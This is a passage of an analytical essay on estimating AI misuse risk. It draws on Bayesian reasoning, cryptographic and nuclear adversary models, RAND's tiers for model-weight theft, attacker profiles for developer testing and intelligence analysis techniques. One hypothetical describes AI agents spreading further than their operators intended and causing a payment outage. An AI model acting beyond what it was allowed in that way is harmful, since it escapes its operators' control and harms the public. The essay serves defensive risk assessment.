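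Companies introduce the opposite bias when they choose which cases to publish, because they favour impressive attackers over dull ones. The two biases don't necessarily cancel out. Careful attackers may make up a smaller share of published cases than of all misuse, and sophisticated attackers a larger share than of all bans. Outsiders can't correct for either bias without knowing how many people the company investigated and what it looked for. Goldstein and Sastry warn that more data of the same kind may not help if the hidden cases differ from the visible ones. They also note that no third party yet verifies whether AI companies would catch a particular kind of misuse.

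A count of bans is therefore a poor measure of how common misuse is. If a company bans twice as many accounts next year, attackers may have doubled in number or its detection may have improved. The cases are much better evidence of what attackers want and how they work. One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of attacker exists, though even a large set of cases can't rule out other kinds.

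### A year without an attack

A clean record proves little about a very rare event, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can put a number on how little. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack made possible by AI is either 0.1% or 2%, and gives the two values even odds. The analyst's estimate is the average, 1.05%. A year then passes without such an attack. Bayes' rule reweights each value by how likely it made that outcome:

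Chance that 2% is right = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 49.5%

The estimate falls from 1.05% to 1.04%. The result is very different for common misuse, such as a kind with a yearly chance of either 5% or 50%.

| | Rare attack (0.1% or 2%) | Common misuse (5% or 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start | 1.05% | 27.5% |
| After one year without a case | 1.04% | 20.5% |
| After ten years without a case | 0.96% | 5.1% |
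| After one year with a case | 1.91% | 45.9% |

Ten years without an incident are almost enough to show that a type of misuse is not common, but they barely change the estimate for a rare attack. A single attack would nearly double that estimate. A year without an attack should lower it slightly, so it is not a sign that one is overdue.

Even this small reduction assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. A quiet 2026 is evidence about the models and attackers of 2026, and new models could make the next year more dangerous. Goldstein and Sastry make the same point about observed use in general, arguing that people who ignored one generation of tools may adopt the next.

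Failed attempts can provide evidence much faster than successful attacks. Suppose there are about 100 serious attempts for every successful attack. If the yearly chance of an attack is 2%, there should be about two attempts a year, and if it is 0.1%, about one every ten years. If investigators notice every attempt, a year with none lowers the estimate from 1.05%, the average of the two rates, to 0.35%. If they notice only one attempt in ten, a year in which they notice none lowers it to 0.96%, about the same as ten years without a successful attack would. Better detection is therefore valuable even when it finds no attempts, because finding none is then stronger evidence that attacks are unlikely.

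The calculation also depends on what counts as an attempt. If investigators who notice everything find exactly one attempt in the year, the estimate rises to 1.5% instead of falling to 0.35%. The way an analyst classifies one ambiguous case, like the chikungunya grant application, could therefore change the estimate more than fourfold. Goldstein and Sastry suggest recording AI misuse in a database modeled on the ones aviation and medicine keep for near misses. It would need a rule for classifying requests that could be innocent or harmful.

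### Predictions that can fail

Researchers can also learn about an unprecedented attack by predicting what it will look like. In a pre-mortem that Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including Juelich, offer nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack may occur, if it is a cyber, biological or chemical attack.

A scenario by itself is hard to prove wrong, because its writer can always say it was only an illustration. A prediction can be tested if people agree beforehand on what would contradict it. For example, if developers predicted that attackers would use an open-weight model, and investigators found that they had used a company's chatbot, the prediction would be wrong and the developers could see that they had guarded against the wrong route.

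One attack could test several predictions at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one group of experts gives each of nine predictions an 80% chance of being right and a rival group gives each 50%. If seven are right, the evidence favours the first group by a factor of about four. If all nine are right, the factor is almost 70. Both factors assume that the predictions are independent, but two predictions about the attackers' choice of model, for example, would probably be right or wrong together.

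The predictions describe how an attack would happen, so nobody can score them properly until one has occurred. Forecasters would learn little from even a perfect score about how soon to expect a second attack. They could get answers sooner by adding dated predictions about more common events, such as how many plots involving AI will come to court by the end of 2027 and what the plotters will have asked the AI for. They could also include conventional attacks. The nine predictions currently exclude these, so an AI-assisted bombing by Boko Haram would not count, however many people it killed.

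## How security engineers specify an attacker

The designers of a new system can't learn from records of past misuse who will attack it. Security engineers had this problem long before AI developers did, and they usually deal with it by writing down what the attacker can do and then checking the defence against that description. This is structured adversary modeling, which describes attackers by stated attributes, evidence and rules instead of free imagination. Some of these attackers are as formidable as any in a thought experiment, but other people can read the description, dispute it and test defences against it.

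### An attacker who controls the network

Cryptographers routinely assume a very strong attacker. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". In its modern form, the principle is that only the key has to stay secret.

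An army can change a stolen key quickly, but it may need years to replace a cipher machine. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace. If an AI developer's safeguard works only while attackers don't understand it, the developer is relying on a secret that may be hard to replace.

Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, described an attacker, the "saboteur", who can obtain any message on the network, alter it, resend it later and impersonate other users. The saboteur is also a legitimate user, so other people will answer their messages. But the saboteur can't break the encryption, learn anyone else's private key or tamper with the public directory of keys.

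In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice encrypts a secret so that only Bob can read it. To confirm receipt, Bob encrypts the same secret for whoever the message names as its sender and sends it back. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and forwards it. Bob then sends back the secret encrypted for the saboteur, who can read it without breaking the encryption. Dolev and Yao prove that a version with the sender's name inside the encrypted part is secure against anything their saboteur can do. Adding another layer of encryption to that version lets the saboteur recover the secret again, even though it sounds safer.

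Dolev and Yao warn that informal arguments for a protocol's security are prone to error. For two families of protocols, they give procedures that determine whether a protocol is secure. Some attacks work only if a user happens to start a conversation that the attacker can exploit. Dolev and Yao still count a protocol as insecure if it is open to such an attack, and they call their definition conservative because it concerns the worst case. In effect, they assume the opportunity will arise, just as a worst-actor thought experiment assumes an attack will happen.

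This is reasonable in cryptography partly because the attacker's powers have limits. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* calls the Dolev–Yao attacker "a very strong adversary", but the attacker can decrypt a message only with the right keys. If the attacker could do anything, every protocol would fail and the test would be useless. The limits also restrict what a proof can show. Researchers later attacked the encryption itself to break a protocol that others had proved secure in a model of this kind.

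Protection also often takes little computation. Adding one bit to a typical secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but the user barely notices the difference. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Trying them all at a trillion keys a second would take about ten billion billion years, but a phone can encrypt a message with such a key in a fraction of a second. When a defence takes so little work, designers don't need to know whether one person or a million people will attack.

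AI safeguards rarely have this advantage. A filter strict enough to stop a persistent expert may also block students, doctors and security researchers with good reasons to ask. The developer then has to weigh the harm of refusing them against the harm from attackers, which requires some idea of how many attackers there are.

### The adversary a nuclear site must defeat

Nuclear regulators use a design basis threat, a fixed description of the adversary that a site must be able to defeat. They do this because guards, fences and vehicle barriers are expensive, and no power company could defend a plant against a foreign army. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such descriptions in its rules since 1979, and requires sites to defend against these threats with "high assurance". The NRC's *Threat Assessment* describes one for sabotage that would release radiation and another for theft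 of material usable in a nuclear weapon.

The sabotage rule, as published on the government's eCFR website, describes attackers who may use violence, stealth or deception. They are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and know enough to find the equipment they need to destroy. They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or more. A site's managers can use this description to plan patrols, and inspectors can use it to stage a mock attack.

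A fixed description of an attacker can become outdated. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the American design basis threat of the 1990s was a team of three, helped by one insider who would provide information but not join the attack. Officials had assumed since the 1970s that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists were unwilling to die. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The attacks of 11 September 2001 involved nearly 20 suicidal attackers in four teams.

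Because the regulator had turned reasonable guesses about terrorists into a specific adversary, it was clear afterwards which guesses were wrong. The NRC later added the phrase about attackers willing to die and required defences against several teams. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the revised rule covered attacks by land, water and internet, but not by air.

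A government normally sets the design basis threat, not the company that has to meet it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* advises states to base their security requirements on an assessment of the threat from both insiders and outsiders. The agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) says the design basis threat should result from that assessment, so states look at evidence about real groups first. Government control matters because a company that pays for its own guards has a financial reason to imagine a weak attacker. AI developers mostly choose for themselves which attackers to describe in their safety policies.

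Governments don't require a site to defeat every attacker they can imagine. An NRC document on the revised rule describes the adversary as one against which private security forces "should reasonably have to defend". This phrase combines judgments about the threat and about what a private company can be expected to do. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a stronger attack is unlikely.

*Threat Modeling Based on a Design Basis Threat for Nuclear Security* explains that the operator is mainly responsible for protecting against attacks up to the design basis threat, and that the state's responsibility grows for stronger ones. A plant's guards can't shoot down an airliner, for example, so protecting the plant from one depends on airport security and the air force. The operator can still limit the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*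 (2014) notes that a 2009 rule required American reactors to have plans for limiting fires and procedures for specific aircraft threats.

A similar division for AI might make developers responsible for stopping novices and criminal gangs, and governments responsible for stopping hostile states. Without an agreed boundary, each could assume the other was handling attackers in between.

### Five tiers of thief

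AI developers have to protect their models from attackers ranging from hobbyists to foreign intelligence services. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, sorted operations to steal a model's weights into five tiers according to the attackers' resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tiers to the theft of know-how, such as an unpublished training method.

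| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
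| 4. Leading state-backed groups, standard operations | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| 5. The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

These are approximate upper limits. Insiders in tier 3 have much less money and expertise than the syndicates but may already have access to what they want to steal. The definitions also give rough frequencies, which most descriptions of attackers leave out. The leading cyber powers can carry out tier 4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve tier 5 for a handful of top priorities. These figures cover the operations they could carry out against all their targets, so they don't show how many operations AI companies will face.

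To match defences to the tiers, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible 38 attack methods would be for each tier. It then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could plausibly use the method it stops. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three lower tiers but feasible for tier 4 or 5. A company that wants protection only from amateurs and criminals can therefore leave out defences against those eight.

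Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about the theft of know-how and listed 44 ways to steal it. The experts considered many of the human methods highly feasible for every tier of attacker. A researcher who says too much at a conference can give away a new training method to someone with hardly any money or skill, so assuming a more powerful thief would add little to the risk of theft. But the training method is much less useful to a thief without computing power, data and engineers, unless they can sell it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately.

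Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the framework as a way to work out what security a company would probably need to protect a given piece of know-how from an attacker with given capabilities. They leave it to the company to choose which tier to prepare for, judging whether such an attacker is likely and whether the protection is worth its cost.

A single scale makes attackers easier to compare but hides differences between them. Tier 3 includes disgruntled employees, terrorist organizations and crime syndicates, because defending against them takes a similar investment. RAND scored the tier on each attack method by whichever actor would be best at it. The scores therefore describe a composite attacker with an employee's access and a syndicate's tools. Such an attacker could exist if a syndicate bribed an employee, but a company that always assumes this will overestimate what most employees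 or syndicates could do alone.

The two highest tiers are also less certain, since experts agreed about them much less than about the three lower tiers. RAND warns that the public record understates advanced attacks, and many national security experts said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of never became public. States also reuse their tools, so another attack may cost them far less than it would cost an attacker starting from nothing.

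### A catalogue of past attacks

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, whereas RAND's tiers describe attackers' resources. MITRE, an American nonprofit, compiled the catalogue and grouped the techniques by purpose, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection or stealing data. Zhang explains that security teams use it to imitate known attackers, plan tests and find gaps in their defences.

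Suppose investigators have linked 40 techniques to a criminal group that attacks hospitals, and a hospital finds that its monitoring would detect 30 of them. The hospital then has ten specific gaps to work on. Someone who had imagined a brilliant hacker instead might have worked on defenses against techniques that this group has never used.

Zhang also describes an older framework, the Cyber Kill Chain from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which divides an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the final aim. Defenders can stop an attack at any stage, so they look for the stage where this is easiest. A worst-actor story tends to focus on the last stage, when the attacker has already overcome every obstacle.

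MITRE compiled ATT&CK from known incidents, so it is much less useful for attacks that haven't happened, and it can't include techniques that no investigator has noticed. It also doesn't show how likely an attacker is to use a technique against a particular organization. Zhang considers frameworks like this poorly suited to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the people the developer worries about may not have acted yet. A related MITRE catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

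The two approaches work well together. SaferAI used both in its models of cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues found that AI helped most with three of ATT&CK's 14 kinds of step: gaining access to a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang surveyed how developers describe attackers in their safety policies and proposes a standard form for developers to fill in. The form has six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The last column of the table shows one of Zhang's worked examples, a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone.

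| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Radicalized researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Uses existing chatbots | Makes breakthroughs in AI | Tier 2 of 5: runs their own copy of a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Tier 3 of 5: has some specific expertise |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Tier 1 of 5: works alone |
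| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, specialized facilities | Tier 2 of 4: shares a university laboratory |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Tier 1 of 5: under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | Tier 4 of 5: one to six months |

This profile can change how a developer tests its model. The researcher already knows a lot of biology, so testing whether the model can answer biology questions would reveal little. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and recruiting participants with doctorates instead of second-year undergraduates. Testers could also supply the steps the researcher would already know, so that the model's failure on those steps doesn't hide useful help with the rest.

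Zhang also profiles a criminal group of five that has more money and more skill with AI but knows less about its target, and wants results within a week. A policy might call both attackers "moderately capable", but a test designed for one would work poorly for the other.

The profile's standard form makes an apparent mistake easy to find. In Zhang's description, the researcher has little experience with AI beyond basic consumer tools, which matches tier 1 for technical sophistication, but the profile lists tier 2. The difference matters because someone who can run their own model can choose one without safeguards, while a chatbot user has to get past the company's refusals.

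Zhang used data on real attackers to set some of the tiers. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, which puts them in the two lowest tiers for money. Even the attacks of 11 September, which cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, reach only the middle tier. An assessor who imagines a terrorist cell with $10 million is therefore imagining a very unusual one.

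The evidence on time is harder to use. Of the 272 cases with usable planning information in an American terrorism database, about 5% took less than a day to plan. For hacking, Zhang uses the time between a break-in and its discovery, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. But the terrorism figures measure preparation before an attack, while the hacking figures leave out any preparation before the break-in. Zhang acknowledges this and treats both as approximations. Data on the most expensive operations are also sparse.

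A larger limitation is that the six attributes describe only what attackers can do, not what they want. Zhang's researcher is "ideologically committed", but this appears only in the written description. Most of the profile would also fit an ordinary graduate student with little money who uses a shared laboratory. The form therefore can't show how many people with these capacities are dangerous.

It also doesn't show which combinations of attributes exist. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four give 12,500 possible profiles (5^5 × 4). Some are hard to imagine, such as an institution of more than 100 people with a budget under $1,000. No developer could test more than a few profiles, so developers need evidence to decide which ones matter. Without it, a careless developer could choose only attackers that its model was sure to withstand.

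Zhang proposes that developers publish their attacker profiles before testing, describe in each model's documentation how the tests matched them, and let an independent body check. Medical researchers and economists register their plans before a trial for a similar reason, because people who choose their measures after seeing the results can choose flattering ones.

The taxonomy itself needs testing. Several teams could read the same description of an attacker, fill in the form separately and compare their answers. If they often chose different tiers, two developers could use the same words but test against different attackers.

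### Severity and likelihood

Security teams must also decide which software flaws to fix first, and they have much more data for this than anyone has about catastrophic misuse of AI. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

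The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how much damage an attacker could do and how hard the flaw is to exploit, for example whether the attacker needs a password or has to trick someone into clicking a link. Like the answer to a worst-actor question, it leaves out how likely an attack is, so a flaw can score close to 10 even if nobody ever tries to exploit it.

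The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model is trained on past attacks and uses information such as whether working attack code is public. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains both EPSS and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), compared the two using attacks observed in October 2023.

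| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws included | Share of fixes that were for exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS chance of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

A team that followed the severity rule would have to fix more than half of all flaws, and 96% of that work would go to flaws that nobody was seen exploiting that month. The likelihood rule takes about a twentieth as much work, but it misses 37% of the exploited flaws, compared with 18% for the severity rule. A flaw it misses could be in a hospital's most important system.

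A team can set priorities better by considering both the severity of a flaw and its likelihood of exploitation. In an invented example, one flaw has a 0.1% chance of being exploited in the next month and would cost a company $10 million, while another has a 20% chance and would cost $500,000. The expected losses are $10,000 and $100,000, so the company should fix the less severe flaw first. If both were cheap to fix, it should fix both, just as cryptographers protect messages without waiting for evidence that someone is listening.

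Even if only 1.4% of 100,000 flaws are exploited, that is 1,400 flaws. If the total more than doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubles. VulnCheck can also count only exploitation that someone has detected.

This method is hard to copy for catastrophic AI misuse because EPSS can learn from thousands of exploited flaws, and there is no comparable record of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks. EPSS estimates also describe attackers in general, so a spy who has chosen one company may look for the flaws that the company left unfixed because their scores were low.

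### Attackers who adapt

In 2008, the US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, similarly criticized the Department of Homeland Security's estimates of bioterrorism risk. The department had compared the risks from 28 biological agents using an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of an attack. Experts gave probabilities for the branches, including the terrorists' own choices, such as which agent to use. The council objected in its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, that this treated intelligent people's decisions as if they were random events.

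Engineers can assign a pump a fixed probability of failure because a pump doesn't adapt to their inspections. Terrorists, however, may see that the government has stockpiled a vaccine against one disease and use a different disease. The council recommended models in which terrorists observe the country's defences and pursue their own goals, and advised the department not to rely on its assessment as it stood.

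In a simple game, a defender has two targets but only one guard, who stops any attack on the target being guarded. The defender loses 10 from a successful attack on the larger target and 4 from one on the smaller. Suppose an analyst believes that attackers choose the larger target 80% of the time. The analyst always keeps the guard there and expects to lose 0.8 per attack (20% of 4). But attackers who notice the guard will always choose the smaller target, so the real loss is 4 per attack, five times the estimate.

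The defender can do better by being unpredictable. If q is the chance that the guard is at the larger target on a given day:

Expected loss from an attack on the larger target = 10 × (1 − q)

Expected loss from an attack on the smaller target = 4 × q

Attackers who know q but not where the guard is today choose whichever target has the higher expected loss. The defender therefore sets q so that the two expected losses are equal. Setting 10 × (1 − q) equal to 4 × q gives q = 10/14, or about 71%, and an expected loss of about 2.9.

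| Time the guard spends at the larger target | Loss if attackers choose the larger target | Loss if attackers choose the smaller target | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 71% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At 71%, the expected loss is the same whichever target the attackers choose, so the defender doesn't need to know what they want. Worst-case reasoning is most useful in cases like this, where it produces a specific plan and a limit on the expected loss from each attack. The plan may also deter some attacks. If attackers gain what the defender loses, and attack only when they expect to gain more than 3, they will attack if the guard never moves but not if it divides its time.

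The best plan depends heavily on the rules of the game. If attackers can see where the guard is just before they act, moving it around no longer helps, and the best plan is to keep it at the larger target and lose 4. If the guard stops only half of the attacks on the target it protects, it should also stay at the larger target, with an expected loss of 5. Against people who always attack the larger target, the mixed plan loses 2.9 per attack on average, while a permanent guard there would lose nothing.

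Many real attackers reuse familiar methods and know little about the defences, so an analyst who assumes a perfectly informed opponent may exaggerate these attackers' skill. The game also leaves out how many attacks to expect.

An AI company with too few reviewers to check every suspicious account could use the same idea. Reviewers could spend most of their time on the most dangerous kinds of request and check a random sample of the rest, so that attackers couldn't count on any topic being unwatched. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the company can't vary its defences after release.

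## How intelligence analysts examine an adversary

Security engineers can specify what an attacker can do and build a defence against anyone with those abilities. Intelligence analysts more often face a particular adversary, such as a foreign government or a militant group, and have to work out what it has, what it wants and what it will do next. Many of them use written procedures called structured analytic techniques. Some start with an imagined disaster, as the worst-actor question does, but also require analysts to explain how it would happen and what signs would reveal it.

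### Why capability and intent need separate evidence

Analysts assess an adversary's capability and intent separately because intent can be harder to observe and quicker to change. A missile silo takes years to build and a satellite can photograph it, while an intention may exist only in the minds of a few people, who can hide it for years or abandon it quickly. The CIA notes in *A Tradecraft Primer*, its introduction to structured techniques, that either is especially hard to understand when an adversary conceals it.

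When intent is hidden, analysts may infer it from capability, reasoning that nobody would build so many missiles without meaning to use them. But a capability is good evidence of intent only if people without that intent rarely acquire it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 10% chance that a government will invade its neighbour, and then learns that it has moved blood supplies to the border. If governments do this before 90% of invasions but in only 5% of other cases, the chance rises to 67%. If the government had only bought lorries, which governments do whether or not they plan a war, the chance would stay at 10%. Similarly, millions of people can ask a chatbot about chemistry, so being able to ask is almost no evidence of what a person wants.

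Inferring intent from capability can also lead an analyst to count the same evidence twice. In the standard formula, threat is capability multiplied by intent. If the analyst estimates intent entirely from what the adversary owns, one photograph of a missile silo raises both factors.

Analysts can judge that an adversary is generally hostile without knowing what it intends to do. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American officials agreed by mid-1946 that Soviet leaders believed conflict with the West was historically destined, but they still didn't know whether those leaders would ever start a war.

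For much of the Cold War, American agencies put more effort into counting Soviet weapons than into judging Soviet political intentions. *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions* says that most of the National Intelligence Estimates (the agencies' joint judgments) under President Jimmy Carter dealt with Soviet strategic forces and military intentions, and that political intentions played little part. The agencies' readers were partly responsible. An internal comment in the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* complains that they kept demanding "hard fact" reporting, which took up much of the analysts' time.

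### Mirror imaging

Analysts who know little about an adversary's aims may substitute their own. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, call this mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would behave much as one's own leaders would in their place. In September 1962, after the first Soviet nuclear missiles had already arrived in Cuba, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put them there because it would be too risky.

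People who assess AI can make the same mistake. A machine-learning researcher who asks "how would I misuse this model?" may think first of retraining it, because that is what they know how to do. Juelich's interviewees described Boko Haram commanders who instead opened new accounts and brought in foreign trainers. Villain bias is nearly the opposite error, because the assessor imagines an attacker as unlike themselves as possible. In both cases, the assessor invents the attacker's motives instead of finding out what they are.

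### Three relatives of the worst-actor question

The CIA's primer includes a technique called high-impact/low-probability analysis, for events that most people consider unlikely and have hardly thought about. The fall of the Shah of Iran and the reunification of Germany were once events of this kind. Analysts define the event precisely and explain why it would matter. They describe one or more plausible routes to it, including triggers such as a leader's sudden illness. For each route, they list indicators, which are observable signs that events have begun to follow it. They also look for things that would prevent the event or soften its effects.

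In What If? analysis, analysts spend less time on the consequences. They assume the event has already happened and work backward, stating what must have occurred at each stage to make it possible. They usually find more than one route, and they again list indicators for each and check them from time to time. With the worst-actor question, the analyst starts with a person and estimates how much harm would follow. Starting with the harm instead means the analyst has to work out which people could have caused it and what else they needed.

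In *Working Back from “What If?”*, former FBI analyst Nate Huber applies the technique to an imaginary terrorist attack with a toxic substance. He sorts the possible attackers into four types by technical skill and organization. A large, skilled group would cause the most harm, but it would have to make large purchases and send several people to watch its targets. A large group without skill would probably make mistakes that police could notice. A skilled person working alone would be the hardest to detect but could do much less damage. An agency that prepared only for the most destructive type might therefore look for signs that a lone attacker would never produce.

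Red team analysis addresses mirror imaging. In the CIA's sense, a red team tries to reproduce how an adversary thinks (at AI companies, the term usually means a team that tries to make a model do something dangerous). Managers recruit people who know the adversary's language, culture and working conditions. The team asks questions in the first person, such as "whom do I trust for advice?", and writes the papers that the adversary's staff might write, including recommendations and decisions.

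These questions bring in constraints that outsiders easily forget. A militant commander may have a rival who would exploit a failure, fighters who expect results this month, and a bomb-maker whose bombs already work. A team playing that commander might turn down an exotic weapon that would be the obvious choice in a worst-actor story. The method can go badly wrong without people who really know the adversary, because outsiders may only act out their own stereotypes.

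### Working backward from an AI-assisted attack

Suppose it is 2028 and criminals using AI agents have stopped card payments across a country for three days. The attackers must have controlled either several payment companies' systems at once or one system that all those companies rely on, and kept that access long enough to prepare. They must have had a model that would help, whether a company's chatbot, an open-weight model or a stolen one. They must also have wanted an outage, or at least been willing to risk one.

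This last condition is hard to meet. Criminals need payment systems too, and a thief who wants money has little reason to shut one down. There are at least three ways around this problem.

| Route to the outage | Possible early sign | Who might notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion: a company refuses to pay, and the group carries out its threat | More threats to halt services, and fewer to publish stolen data | Payment companies, police |
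| Sabotage: a hostile state hires or protects the group | Intruders who stay for months and steal nothing | Payment companies, intelligence agencies |
| Accident: AI agents spread further than the group intended | Small outages that brought the attackers no benefit | AI developers, security firms |

Only the sabotage route involves someone who set out to harm the whole country. An assessor who started with the worst actor would probably have found that route but could easily have missed the other two. A backup way to pay for food and fuel would help in all three cases. Limits on what AI agents can do without approval would help mainly with accidents.

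Signs that often appear in ordinary times are of little use for predicting an attack, however alarming they look. Suppose one week in a thousand comes just before an attack, and a certain sign appears in 80% of those weeks. If the sign also appears in 10% of ordinary weeks, a week with the sign has only a 0.8% chance of coming just before an attack. If it appears in 0.1% of ordinary weeks, the chance is 44%.

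None of this gives the probability of the outage. Artner and colleagues describe a What If? exercise by several American agencies that covered an event's possible causes, timing, actors, targets and methods but deliberately left out its likelihood. Huber thinks that focusing on indicators instead of consequences reduces bias. This is plausible, but Huber does not test it, and the experiments on imagination suggest that working out in detail how an attack would happen may make it seem more likely.

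### Testing rival explanations

An analyst who has thought of one explanation for an adversary's behaviour may notice mainly the evidence that supports it (confirmation bias). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter this, and described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible explanation in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

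A small example is the grant application that Anthropic's systems blocked, which proposed research that would have changed how the chikungunya virus spreads. The ratings are only illustrative.

| Evidence | Vaccine researcher | State weapons programme | Terrorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work could make the virus more dangerous | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The user wanted to describe the project to a funder | Consistent | Somewhat inconsistent | Inconsistent |
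| The user asked a commercial chatbot, which may keep records | Consistent | Somewhat inconsistent | Somewhat inconsistent |

The most frightening fact, in the top row, fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them. Heuer called evidence that does help "diagnostic". Someone looking for the worst actor would probably have considered only that row.

ACH has no step for considering how common each kind of person is, so the table starts with all three explanations equally likely. If a thousand vaccine researchers write such applications for every weapons programme that does, a researcher is a much more likely explanation before the analyst looks at any evidence.

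### What "unlikely" means

In 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

American and British intelligence agencies now attach numbers to words that express probability. On the American scale, "almost no chance" means 1 to 5%, "unlikely" means 20 to 45% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. On the British scale, a "remote chance" is no more than 5% and a "realistic possibility" is 40 to 50%, which is much higher than many readers would guess. Analysts in both countries state separately how confident they are, because a 50% estimate based on good sources differs from one based on almost nothing.

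Analysts' verbal probability scales work well for events such as elections and invasions, but they are too coarse for tail risks, where assessors need to give the number itself. A 2% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack carries twenty times the expected harm of a 0.1% chance, yet a British analyst would call both a "remote chance", and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%.

### Team B and Soviet forces

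In the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to the president thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union and proposed that a rival group examine the same secret evidence. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three outside panels, together called Team B, studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was the most controversial.

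Pipes's panel accused the agencies of mirror imaging. American leaders saw nuclear war as a disaster to prevent, and the panel thought analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders did too. In its view, the Soviet Union wanted military superiority and was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The objection had some basis, since Soviet military writers did discuss how to win such a war.

The panel then made its own mistake, which the political scientist Robert Farley calls "inferring capabilities from intentions" in *Team B* (2004). It decided what the Soviet Union wanted and inferred from that which capabilities the country must have. The clearest example was its assessment of systems for detecting American submarines without using sound. The panel had no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed such a system, but it reasoned that the navy would surely have wanted one. It therefore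 found the apparent absence of a system hard to understand and suggested that the navy might already have deployed one.

If investigators would be more likely to find evidence when a weapon exists than when it doesn't, a failed search should lower an analyst's estimate that the adversary has one. If the adversary would hide everything perfectly, the estimate should stay the same. It should rise only if investigators would be less likely to find evidence when the weapon exists. An analyst who treats a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment holds a belief that no search could disprove.

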